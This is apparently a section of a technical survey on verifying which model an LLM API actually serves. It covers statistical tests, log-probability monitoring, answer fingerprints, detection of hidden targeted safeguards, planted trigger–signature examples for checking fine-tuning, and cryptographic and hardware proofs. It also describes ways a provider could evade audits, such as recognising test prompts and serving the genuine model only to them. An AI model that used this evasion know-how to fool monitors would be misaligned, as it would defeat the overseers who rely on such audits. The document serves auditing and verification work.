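| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
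| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The rank-based test's advantage was modest except for 4-bit Gemma, and both tests were poor at detecting 8-bit models. Both were far better at detecting a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules. The rank-based test averaged between 0.86 and 0.90 on that task.

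On live services, both tests nearly always flagged Llama from Nebius and Novita. They disagreed about Mistral from Hugging Face, which MMD flagged every time and the rank-based test flagged only 19% of the time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers put the space back, MMD flagged Mistral only 21% of the time. Testers can catch causes like this by reading some of the answers before accusing a provider.

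No one has tried the test against a provider who knows exactly how it works. Such a provider could use the genuine model to answer the prompts most likely to produce unusual ranks.

### Log probabilities

An API that reports log probabilities can greatly reduce the sampling a tester needs. In the earlier example, the trusted copy gives "42" a probability of 0.30, so its log probability is −1.20. An API whose model gives it 0.20 would report −1.61. One request is enough to show this difference, while 400 sampled answers could provide only suggestive evidence of it.

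Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, judged this the strongest software check they examined. But the log probabilities varied slightly when they ran identical weights with different software versions and on different Nvidia chips. The tester therefore has to measure how much the log probabilities vary between set-ups running the genuine model before treating a difference as suspicious.

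Providers can also withhold log probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek reported them for up to 20 candidate tokens at each step, Together AI reported them for only one, and Amazon Bedrock, Nebius and Anthropic reported none. A dishonest provider that reports log probabilities could return the genuine model's values whenever a request looks like a test.

The returned text can be precise evidence if the provider synchronises its seeds with the tester's, which ordinary APIs don't do. A seed is the starting value for generating the numbers that software uses to pick each token, so a trusted copy with the same seed should make nearly the same choices. *DiFR* (2025) uses this to separate 4-bit models from correctly served ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

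### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Language models are bad at producing random outputs, and their biases differ from model to model. Bruckner (2026, *One Token Is Enough*) asked models 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

Bruckner turned this into a fingerprint with ten small tasks, such as naming a colour or flipping a coin, in each of four languages. He collected answers from 165 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. The answers, about 326,000 in all, cost $34.44. He compared two fingerprints by averaging the Jensen–Shannon divergence over the 40 combinations of task and language. This divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

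To measure accuracy, he split each model's answers in half and checked whether the halves matched each other better than they matched other models' answers. At the threshold where both kinds of error were equally common, the method rejected 7.3% of genuine matches and accepted 7.3% of false ones. With only eight combinations, or about 120 one-word answers, the error rate rose to 10.6%.

A 7.3% error rate is low enough for choosing which endpoints to examine further, but too high to justify an accusation. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints serve the wrong model, the test will catch about 46 of them but also flag about 69 that serve the right one, so only 40% of the flagged endpoints will be serving the wrong model. The rate also understates the error to expect in a real audit, because the two halves came from the same mix of providers. The test performed worse when Bruckner compared a model from one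 provider with the same model from another.

Ten of the 34 such pairs of providers differed by more than Bruckner's cut-off, which was the distance that 95% of pairs of different models exceed. This shows only that the ten pairs differed more than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models, so Bruckner overstates his result when he writes that they differed more than two distinct models typically do. He notes that quantization or updated weights could explain the gaps.

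Bruckner's most striking match involved Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model. Its fingerprint was as close to that of an open-weight Qwen model as the fingerprints of two halves of one model's answers usually are to each other. This suggests the two models are related but doesn't prove they have the same weights. Fingerprints can also mislead about ancestry, since he found that a model Nvidia had built from Llama looked more like Qwen.

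Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use a similar idea but produce a p-value. They ask five multiple-choice questions 50 times each and use a chi-squared test for each question to compare the answer counts with a stored set from a trusted source. They then combine the five p-values, giving most weight to the smallest. If the p-value of 0.02 from the "42" example came with four others of 0.5, the combined value would be about 0.10, too high to justify a flag.

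They tried all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models, with one posing as the other. For the four claimed models they examined most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time, and an audit of one of these models cost between $0.003 and $0.048. But each test involved complete replacement with a different model, which is the easiest case to detect. For some models, a minor change of settings made the test reject an endpoint that was serving the correct model.

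Miao and colleagues mostly used the developers' official APIs as their trusted source, so their method also applies to closed-weight models, as long as the tester trusts the official API.

### Quantized models and withheld information

Cai and colleagues put several methods through the tactics that a provider might use to save money without being caught. Quantization alone defeated most methods that rely only on text:

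| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise the model's writing | Between 48.7% and 51.7% accurate at telling quantized from original models, about the same as guessing |
| Ask the model what it is | Usually gave the right family and developer, but under 5% success on size or precision |
| MMD test | Under 20% power against 8-bit versions of smaller models |
| Compare benchmark scores | Quantized models usually scored within the normal variation |
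| Compare answers with randomness turned off | No API answer exactly matched the local copy's in 100 queries |

The classifier fails because quantization leaves the writing style nearly unchanged. An earlier study had found the same approach about 98% accurate at telling different models apart. The last method would instead flag every provider, including honest ones.

The MMD result is worse than Gao and colleagues reported for 8-bit models, although both teams used 50-token continuations of Wikipedia text. Zhu and colleagues' results support the worse result. Quantization also seems easier to detect in some cases than in others. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that detecting a 4-bit substitute depended on both the model and the prompt. It also compared two runs of the same 16-bit model, and the test correctly treated them as alike. Any tester can easily add this control.

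Withholding information made detection harder still. If a provider doesn't disclose its temperature, which sets how random the answers are, it can blame a low benchmark score on the temperature instead of a weaker model. A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send them to the genuine model. A system prompt as short as "You are LLaMA" was usually enough to make other models give the wrong name. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method could reliably catch a determined provider, and also assessed trusted hardware as an alternative.

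### Why mixtures are hard to detect

A provider can also send only some requests to the cheaper model. Suppose it does so at random for a fraction $e$ of requests. If $R$ is the cheaper model's distribution, the API's distribution is

$$Q = (1-e)P + eR$$

$\text{MMD}^2$ is the squared distance between the average features of the two sources, where the features, for the Hamming kernel, record which token appears at each position. Writing $\mu$ for these averages,

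$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \lVert \mu_P - \mu_Q \rVert^2 = \lVert e(\mu_P - \mu_R) \rVert^2 = e^2\,\text{MMD}^2(P,R)$$

When a substitute supplies 10% of the answers, the discrepancy is 1% as large as when it supplies all of them. If the two sources are the same, the estimated discrepancy varies by chance by an amount proportional to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of answers from each source. To detect a substitute that supplies a fraction $e$ of the answers as clearly as a complete replacement, the tester must therefore multiply $N$ by $1/e^2$, which is 100 when $e$ is 10%.

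The audit would then need 25,000 answers instead of the standard 250, or 1,000 for each of 25 prompts. This is still affordable, since the Wikipedia audit of the most expensive endpoint Gao and colleagues tested would cost $14 instead of $0.14. But a provider could easily notice someone asking for the same continuation 1,000 times. The "42" example has the same problem. If the cheaper model outputs "42" 20% of the time, the tester needs about 290 answers from each source for an 80% chance of detecting a full replacement, and about 32,600 for the same chance of detecting a 10% mixture.

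Cai and colleagues saw this effect in practice. With larger models, MMD could detect an 8-bit version when it served every request. When that version answered only 20% of requests, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false alarm rate.

The $e^2$ rule assumes that the provider chooses which requests to reroute at random. If it instead reroutes every request on one subject, as a safeguard might, and that subject makes up 10% of the tester's prompts, the discrepancy falls by a factor of 10 instead of 100. The tester can make the rerouting even easier to detect by analysing that subject separately.

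A tester who already knows how often the cheaper model gives each answer can use the same equation to estimate $e$. Suppose the trusted copy says "42" 30% of the time, the API 20% and the suspected substitute 10%. The API's rate is halfway between the other two, so about half of its answers came from the substitute. If the substitute never said "42", the same API rate would mean that about a third did. Miao and colleagues use several questions together to work out both the substitute and its share of the answers, and their estimates became more accurate with more answers. They tested this only in simulations in which the share stayed constant.

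### Counting unusual answers

A small mixture hardly changes the average answer, but some of the substitute's answers may look very odd to the trusted copy. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, count these odd answers. For each token $t$ in an answer, the trusted copy computes the surprise $s_t$ (minus the log probability), the surprise $H_t$ it would expect on average, and the variance $\sigma_t^2$. The score of the whole answer is

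$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

An answer with a score above 3 counts as odd. Suppose honest providers produce at most seven odd answers in 200, and half of the substitute's answers are odd. If a provider used the substitute for 10% of its answers, it would add about ten odd ones, usually enough to bring the total above seven.

The method also accounts for differences in settings, which the other tests mostly ignore. Honest providers run the same weights with different temperatures, default system prompts and penalties for repeating words, often without documenting them. Mei and colleagues first adjust the temperature in their calculation to fit the API's answers as a group. They then set the threshold high enough to cover 16 to 19 plausible configurations. Without the repetition penalties in those configurations, their test flagged the developer's own endpoint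 in 27% of audits.

This wider definition of honesty weakened the older tests. With thresholds that covered the same configurations, adapted versions of MMD and the rank-based test had no power to detect a 10% mixture in 200 requests. Mei and colleagues ran this comparison and had an interest in the outcome, but it shows a limit of the earlier results, which depend on the assumption that the tester knows the provider's settings.

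Their own test flagged each of 26 ordinary endpoints in at most 6.9% of audits. They judged these endpoints honest from the providers' documentation and a short check of the temperature setting, so some could have been serving altered models that the test missed. For an API that claimed to serve Qwen3.8-27B, the chance of detecting a 10% mixture with 200 requests varied a lot:

| Substitute | Answers up to 30 tokens | Answers up to 400 tokens |
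|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

In the last case, the longer answers gave almost no evidence, whatever the number of requests. Even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers coming from the older model, the test detected the substitution only 7% of the time.

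## Testing closed models when no trusted copy exists

Only a developer and the companies that host its models can run the weights of a closed model such as GPT-4o or Claude. Miao and colleagues therefore treated the developer's own API as the trusted copy. This method can expose a dishonest reseller, but not a change the developer made itself. To look for such changes, researchers have to compare what they can access from outside.

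| Comparison | What a difference shows | What agreement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One endpoint on two dates | Something changed in between, in the model or around it | The alteration may predate both tests |
| A research account and an ordinary one | The two accounts get different treatment | Both may get the altered model |
| One model on two cloud hosts | At least one host serves it differently | Both may have received the same altered weights |
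| The reported model name and the observed behaviour | The name is wrong, or the model behind it has changed | A similar model might pass the same tests |

A difference between two endpoints doesn't show which one is genuine. If a model scores 80% on a test through a research account and 70% through an ordinary account, the provider may be weakening the answers its customers get, or it may be giving the researcher something better than the product.

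### One endpoint over time

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) made this comparison well known. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, while GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. GPT-4's accuracy fell partly because it had become less likely to reason step by step when asked. OpenAI had labelled the March and June versions as different, so the study measured the effect of declared updates, not changes to a supposedly fixed snapshot.

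Newer monitors check for changes in endpoints that are supposed to stay the same. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints from ten providers, and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens in each reply. These values vary even when the model is unchanged, partly because a chip processes other customers' requests at the same time. The team therefore averaged the values over 24 requests, compared each average with the next, and flagged only jumps at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual variation.

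They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models. Going by the counts for each provider, one of the three was at xAI and two were at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI's own 19 endpoints had none in a combined 6.9 years of tracking, whereas the average rate would have produced about six. So OpenAI's fixed snapshots seem more stable than most, at least in how they respond to "x".

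No provider confirmed a specific change. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

This monitoring costs about $0.14 per endpoint per year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test. But only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter reported log probabilities. Providers can also unintentionally make the method more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, and the monitor had been requesting only one.

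Where an API returns only text, a tester can use prompts on which the model is almost undecided. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, call these "border inputs". Before choosing a token, the model gives each candidate a score. If the top two scores differ by $\delta$, all others are far behind, and the temperature is $T$, the leading token has probability

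$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta/T}}$$

Suppose the two tokens are tied and an update opens a gap of 0.01 between their scores. At a temperature of 1, the favored token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and a tester would need hundreds of thousands of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so the other answer almost never appears. The tester finds border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that get more than one answer.

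The team monitored 53 endpoints in this way for 23 days, with up to five prompts each, and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog explains one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company began sending requests for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 to a different model, Ministral 3 14B. A program using the old name would have kept running, so a researcher who didn't read the changelog could have learned of the switch only from the answers.

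### Finding the cause of a change

Studies of the GPT-4o snapshot dated 6 August 2024 have produced results that are hard to reconcile. The log probability monitor detected no change in it between June and December 2025. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) repeatedly gave it the same physics task, collecting ten answers each time, and found that its average score varied with the hour and the day of the week. A researcher who tested it on a Monday morning and again on a Friday night might therefore find a difference even if the model had not been updated.

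*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a far bigger shift. It used the snapshot to evaluate other AI agents and measured how strongly the evaluator's judgements were coupled to the agents' preferences. The measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation. Chance can't explain the gap, but runs in one batch share the same code, libraries and network conditions, so a single fault that makes the program discard the answers could produce an exact zero in every run. The paper reports checking the protocol and the endpoint's name, which makes such a fault less likely but doesn't rule it out.

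Even when researchers can date a shift precisely, it may turn out to be one the developer had announced. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) followed GPT models for 18 months on one task, predicting a property of materials called the bandgap. The typical error changed by almost half a unit in a single day. The paper calls the update undocumented, but it also attributes the shift to an endpoint change on 20 November 2024 and cites OpenAI for it.

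Small score changes are even weaker evidence that a model has changed. *GardenBench* (2026) scored commercial models every day from 17 to 31 August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on the first day and lost to it on 23 and 26 August, yet no model showed a consistent trend. Researchers who compare one day before a suspected update with one day after could easily mistake this variation for a change in the model.

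Testers can check for faults in their own code by running the same code against an unrelated provider's endpoint. If results from both endpoints shift on the same day, the fault is probably in the code. Testers also have to allow for repeated testing, because an hourly test with a 1% false alarm rate will raise about 88 false alarms a year on a model that never changes. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) therefore add up the evidence across tests and report a change only when the total passes a threshold. When they changed the model on their own server, their monitor detected every kind of change at the next check except a small reduction in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 checks.

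### One model on several hosts

Leshin and colleagues also compared companies that host Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Their method uses only the model's answers, so it would also work on a closed model. In November 2025, Moonshot's own endpoint was completely stable, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint found a change. In December, the monitor flagged another host, Parasail, whose staff confirmed that a machine had failed and that they had moved to a different hardware supplier. It is rare for the cause of a change to be confirmed, and in this case the intent was harmless.

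The same project scores each host by its distance from the pooled answers of all the others. The host that differs most may not be the unfaithful one. If most hosts had copied the same faulty configuration, the correctly configured host would stand out. A tester can check this for Kimi K2 by running the published weights. For a closed model, the obvious reference is the developer's own endpoint, but the developer is the company the researcher wants to check.

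The log probability study found weak evidence that closed models may change more often on Azure than on OpenAI. Azure's four endpoints had two suspected changes in a combined 1.6 years, while OpenAI's had none in 6.9. If changes were equally likely on either host, there would be about a 4% chance of both occurring on Azure. That isn't enough to accuse anyone, since the endpoints were not matched model for model.

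### Research accounts and ordinary accounts

An ordinary customer account can give the researcher the second source that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call for. The researcher sends the same prompts with the same settings to the research account and the customer account, and has someone grade the answers without telling them which account each answer came from.

Suppose the research account solves 160 of 200 tasks and the ordinary account solves 140. Treated as separate samples, the scores are 2.3 standard errors apart. But both accounts had the same tasks, so the researcher can focus on the tasks that only one account solved. If the research account alone solved 30 and the ordinary account alone solved 10, the probability of a split at least this uneven between equivalent accounts is about 0.002.

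This is strong evidence that the two accounts are treated differently, but weak evidence that researchers in general are. The accounts could differ for other reasons. Providers often release an update to some customers first, and OpenAI's cyber checks on GPT-5.3-Codex could reroute a whole account because of its earlier requests. Testing more accounts would separate these explanations, but sending more prompts from the same two wouldn't. If the researcher opens eight similar accounts and picks four at random to identify as research accounts, there is a 1 in 70 chance that those four all outscore the other four by luck.

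The ordinary accounts also have to look like any other customer's. A provider could link them through payment details or network addresses, or notice the same unusual prompt arriving twice in one minute. The researcher can avoid sending matching prompts by drawing different ones for each account from one large pool, and can send them at random times. This makes the comparison less precise than giving both accounts identical tasks.

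### Providers that recognise a test

A provider could evade this test without identifying the researcher, because an hourly request for the letter "x" is easy to spot. After an update, it could return stored log probabilities from the old model. Chauvin and Le Merrer's team acknowledges this, but argues that doing so would risk visible inconsistencies elsewhere and more embarrassment than the undisclosed update itself.

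Work on auditing yes-or-no decision systems shows how little a provider may need to change. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* gives the example of an audit with 400 queries, half from each of two groups. If the gap between the groups' approval rates is one percentage point above the permitted limit, the company can pass by changing two answers. Suppose the auditor has planted 20 canaries, whose true answers it already knows, and the company can't pick them out. The chance of catching the manipulation is then

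$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2}{400}\right)^{20} \approx 10\%$$

The paper proposes that the company answer a much larger set of questions and commit to its answers. The auditor then reads only the answers it wants, using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up entries in a database without revealing which ones. Because the company doesn't know which answers the auditor reads, it has to falsify many more to be confident of passing, which makes it easier to catch. For a language model, someone would have to pay to generate many long answers that nobody reads.

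An easier defence is to spread the questions out. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* assumes the worst case, in which the company receives all the queries at once and knows they are part of an audit. An auditor who mixes the queries into weeks of normal work makes them harder for the company to recognise, and can use early answers to choose later questions.

Several auditors could share the work so that no single account stands out, but then one of them may be colluding with the company. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) addresses this risk partly by having auditors report over many rounds, which builds up a history that the others can use to check each new report.

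These papers show what a provider could do. The real case that *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits* relies on, Meta's cleaning of its Ad Library, involved an archive of advertisements, not a language model.

### Changes that affect very few requests

Random testing is nearly useless against a change that applies only to certain subjects. The safeguard that Anthropic briefly hid in Claude Fable 5 was due to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to the passage that Willison quotes. If each request has that chance of triggering it, the number of requests needed for a 95% chance of meeting at least one case is

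$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.0003)} \approx 10{,}000$$

This is optimistic, because Anthropic expected most cases to come from a small number of organisations. Someone who sends 10,000 requests about cooking and tax law will probably encounter none.

The researcher also has to recognise an altered answer. Suppose the model normally fails 20% of tasks, and the safeguard raises that to 60% on the requests it affects. In 10,000 requests, about three will trigger the safeguard, adding roughly one failure to an expected 2,000. Chance moves the number of failures by about 40 in either direction. Even if the researcher knew the normal failure rate exactly, they would need about 87 million requests to detect the change from the overall rate.

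Targeted prompts greatly reduce the number of requests needed. If the safeguard catches half of all requests about training language models, five such requests have a 97% chance of triggering it at least once. With 100 tasks on that subject, the expected failure rate is 40%. If the model fails 20% of 100 equally hard tasks on another subject, the difference is about three standard errors. Detecting it therefore takes 200 targeted requests, compared with 87 million untargeted ones.

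The comparison depends on the control tasks being equally hard. One way to build them is to take a piece of code with a bug and write two versions with the same mathematics and the same mistake, one that trains a language model and one that fits a weather forecast. If the model being tested repairs the weather version far more often, the subject seems to matter. But language-model code might also be harder for any model to repair. The researcher can check by giving both versions to another company's model, which should also do worse on the language-model version if that explanation is right.

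Testers need even fewer requests if they use tasks the model is known to solve. If it has solved a task 98% of the time, three failures in ten new attempts would happen by chance less than once in a thousand. The tasks also need an objective result, such as code that runs and gives the right number, because a deliberately vague answer can still read well.

All this assumes the researcher has guessed the subject. Without a guess, the researcher could screen 40 subjects with 100 pairs of tasks each, for 8,000 requests. The Bonferroni correction would then require a difference of about 3.2 standard errors. A real effect of the size above would only just reach that threshold, so a second round on the most suspicious subjects would be worth the money. A safeguard that depends on the account as well as the subject could still go undetected.

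### Fine-tuning jobs

A researcher who uses a fine-tuning service has to trust that the provider trained the model as requested. The provider may have filtered out some of the examples, started from a different base model, or added its own safety training. In studies of how easily fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards, any of these changes could make the model look more robust than it is.

Zhang, Pal and colleagues (2024), in *vTune*, check whether the provider used the supplied data by planting examples with a predictable effect:

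1. The user copies a few examples from the dataset, typically 0.5% of it.
2. The user adds an odd phrase, the trigger, to the end of each copied prompt, and an unrelated phrase, the signature, to the start of each answer.
3. The user mixes these with the rest of the data and submits the job.
4. Afterwards, the user sends prompts that end in the trigger and counts the answers that begin with the signature.

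If an untrained model would produce the signature with probability at most $p$, the chance of seeing it at least $k$ times in $N$ prompts is at most

$$\sum_{i=k}^{N} \binom{N}{i} p^i (1-p)^{N-i}$$

Even if $p$ were as high as one in 10,000, the probability of getting five signatures in ten prompts would be about $2.5 \times 10^{-18}$. Zhang and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's service with GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 1,500 recipe examples and 1,500 maths examples. Every planted prompt produced its signature.

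The test proves only that the model learned from at least some of the planted examples, which does not establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that OpenAI was performing the service as stated. They calculate that with 50 planted examples among 10,000, and half of the signatures required for a pass, a provider would have to train on 51% of the data for an even chance of passing. But the calculation assumes that the model can reproduce the signature for a planted example only if it trained on that example. All the planted examples share one trigger and one signature, and in another of the paper's experiments five were enough to teach the pattern. A random fifth of the data would contain at least five of the 50 about 98% of the time, so a provider that trained on only that fifth might well pass.

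The repetition also makes the planted examples easier to find. GPT-4o missed them in all the larger datasets, but a simple search for frequently repeated ten-word phrases found them after covering only 0.5% of the recipe data. Zhang and colleagues reply that the provider wouldn't know what length of phrase to look for, though it could try several with little effort.

Using many different pairs of triggers and signatures would help with both problems, and would also allow a test for filtering. Suppose a dataset has 9,900 ordinary examples and 100 about dangerous chemistry. A signature planted in the ordinary examples can still appear if the provider deletes all the chemistry. If the user plants a separate signature in the chemistry examples and only the ordinary one appears, filtering is probably the explanation. But a model trained on all the data can also fail to learn a signature. On a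 set of Japanese news summaries, the Llama 2 model that Zhang and colleagues trained themselves produced the signature only 36% of the time.

A successful test does not prove which base model the service used, how many passes it made through the data, or which training method it applied. It also cannot rule out extra safety training, since a model can learn the signature and also learn to refuse. To check for extra safety training, the user can submit a second job with harmless data and compare how often the resulting model and the original model refuse requests. A large increase in refusals would suggest that the service adds something of its own.

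Stronger evidence requires the provider's help. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes protocols a developer can use to convince a verifier of what data produced a set of weights. One of them relies on models briefly retaining recent training examples unusually well. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) presents a cryptographic proof that covers the starting model, the training program and the dataset, but the starting model is public. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method for proprietary models in which the provider records the training so that a client can check parts of it later.

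### A reference copy held by a third party

A custodian independent of the developer could provide a trusted copy. The developer would deposit the weights, system prompt and serving settings of a named snapshot with the custodian, which would run the model on its own machines. Researchers could then apply the statistical tests used for open-weight models without seeing the weights.

A deposited copy would resolve the problem of two endpoints that differ, because the developer has declared that copy to be the model. If the API's answers don't match the copy's, the API isn't serving the model the developer declared. A developer could deposit a doctored copy, but would then have to serve the doctored version to everyone or fail the comparison. Rare safeguards would also be easier to study, because the researcher could send the same 100 prompts on a suspect subject to both the deposited copy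 and the API, without having to invent equally hard control tasks.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes something similar, but to prove that a developer trained only on the data it had declared. The developer would hand over encrypted snapshots from the whole training run. A data trust would check them in secret or pass them to outside verifiers legally bound to secrecy.

Developers object, with good reason, that a second copy of a model gives thieves another place to steal it from. Large models are also expensive to run, and a deposited copy goes out of date with every update. The custodian could instead run a private set of prompts when a snapshot is released and keep only the answers and log probabilities. This is much cheaper and doesn't put the weights at risk, but researchers can't later test anything the prompts didn't cover, and each prompt becomes less useful once the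 developer has seen it. Full deposits therefore make the most sense for the few snapshots whose safety evaluations governments or other companies rely on.

Researchers would have to trust the custodian not to collude with the developer. They would also have to study the model itself, because if the developer trained a hidden behaviour into the weights, comparing the API with the deposited copy would not reveal it.

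## Cryptographic and hardware evidence

A provider that won't deposit its weights with anyone can still prove which model answered a request. It first publishes a commitment, a value that binds it to one model without revealing that model, and then supplies evidence linking each answer to that value. The evidence can be a mathematical proof, a signed statement from the hardware, or a compact record of the model's internal numbers. Unlike the statistical tests, these methods generally need the provider's cooperation.

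### Committing to a model

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash, that is often 256 bits long. Changing a single model weight produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A provider that publishes a model snapshot's hash in March therefore can't pass off different weights as that snapshot in June.

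Anyone can compute the hash of an open-weight model and compare it with the published hash. For a closed model, Cai and colleagues suggest treating the model's name as an alias for particular weights and checking that the hash behind the name never changes. This would expose a later change of weights, but not an alteration the provider made before publishing the hash.

The commitment should also cover the configuration, including the system prompt. Someone could guess the wording of a short prompt, hash each guess and look for a match, so the provider hashes the prompt together with a long random number that it keeps secret.

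A hash alone doesn't show which model answered, since a provider could publish the hash of its best model and serve a cheaper one.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) lists its three properties: an honest prover can convince the verifier, a dishonest one can't prove a false statement, and the verifier learns only that the statement is true. (In practice, a cheat has a negligible chance of success.) Here the statement is that the committed weights produced this answer from this prompt. A typical proof works like this:

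1. The provider rewrites the model as exact arithmetic on whole numbers.
2. It runs the model and commits to the intermediate results.
3. Random numbers, chosen after that commitment, determine which equations the provider has to satisfy. A hash of the commitment usually supplies them, so the verifier need not be online.
4. The verifier checks the equations without having the weights.

Checking can take far less work than recomputing. Suppose the provider claims that $C = AB$, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Ordinary matrix multiplication takes 69 billion multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random vector $r$ and test whether

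$$A(Br) = Cr$$

which takes about 50 million. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime $p$, a false $C$ passes with probability at most $1/p$. Proof systems extend this idea to matrices that the verifier never sees.

Generating the proof is the slow part. *DiFR* reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 986 seconds to commit to Llama 2 13B and 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. It also repeats an overly pessimistic estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take 23 days of committing and 18 days of proving. The owner commits to the model's parameters, as *Generating Privacy-Preserving Personalized Advice with Zero-Knowledge Proofs and LLMs* (2025) explains, and shouldn't have to repeat this for every token. A prover can also process many tokens in one pass.

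Newer systems do so. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents one and compares it with FlashProve, a system from Anthropic:

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion |
| Speed on one chip | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | About 111 tokens per second, in batches |
| Longest text | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
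| Proof size | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | About 19 MB per request |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

Producing a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core. But Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable in its current form suits only open-weight models. The table is only a rough comparison because the chips and models differ and Solberg is describing a rival system.

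Both systems' proofs cover a whole-number version of the model, which behaves slightly differently from the usual one. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions in a standard text collection. At that rate, almost any answer longer than a few dozen tokens would differ somewhere. To prove its answers with Sable, a provider would therefore have to serve customers the whole-number version. The loss of quality might be acceptable, since the whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

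In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid the substitution by proving randomly chosen pieces of the ordinary computation, allowing for rounding. If a fraction $\sigma$ of the computation is wrong, $k$ random samples all miss it with probability $(1-\sigma)^k$. At Song's default of $\sigma = 0.5$ and $k = 105$, this is $2^{-105}$, so even a provider that tried $2^{64}$ times would have a negligible chance of passing. However, this guarantee applies only when at least half of the computation is wrong. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 691 samples in each of three groups, about 6.6 times the work.

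Song found no false rejections among about 3.8 million pieces of honest computation. However, the main demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds, and there is still no proof that the method's fastest version reveals nothing about the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) extends sampled proofs to models with up to 70 billion parameters, though Song says that prototype gives up the zero-knowledge guarantee. Its authors work for a company that intends to deploy the method. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds by accepting a higher chance that a single instance of cheating goes undetected. This suits an auditor who sends many requests, or a provider that faces a penalty if caught.

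Proofs can cover a model's training and data as well as single answers. In ZkAudit, the system described in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), the developer first publishes hashes of its training data and weights and proves that honest training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can then request any function of the data and weights, such as a count of copyrighted items, and receive the result with a proof. The auditor learns the model's architecture but not its weights. ZkAudit can't detect whether someone planted harmful examples in the data before training. Proving a whole training run is also far harder than proving a single answer, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

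### Attestation from trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated area of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the machine's owner can't read or change what runs there. The researcher can verify an enclave as follows:

1. The chip hashes the software that starts in the enclave.
2. That software creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private.
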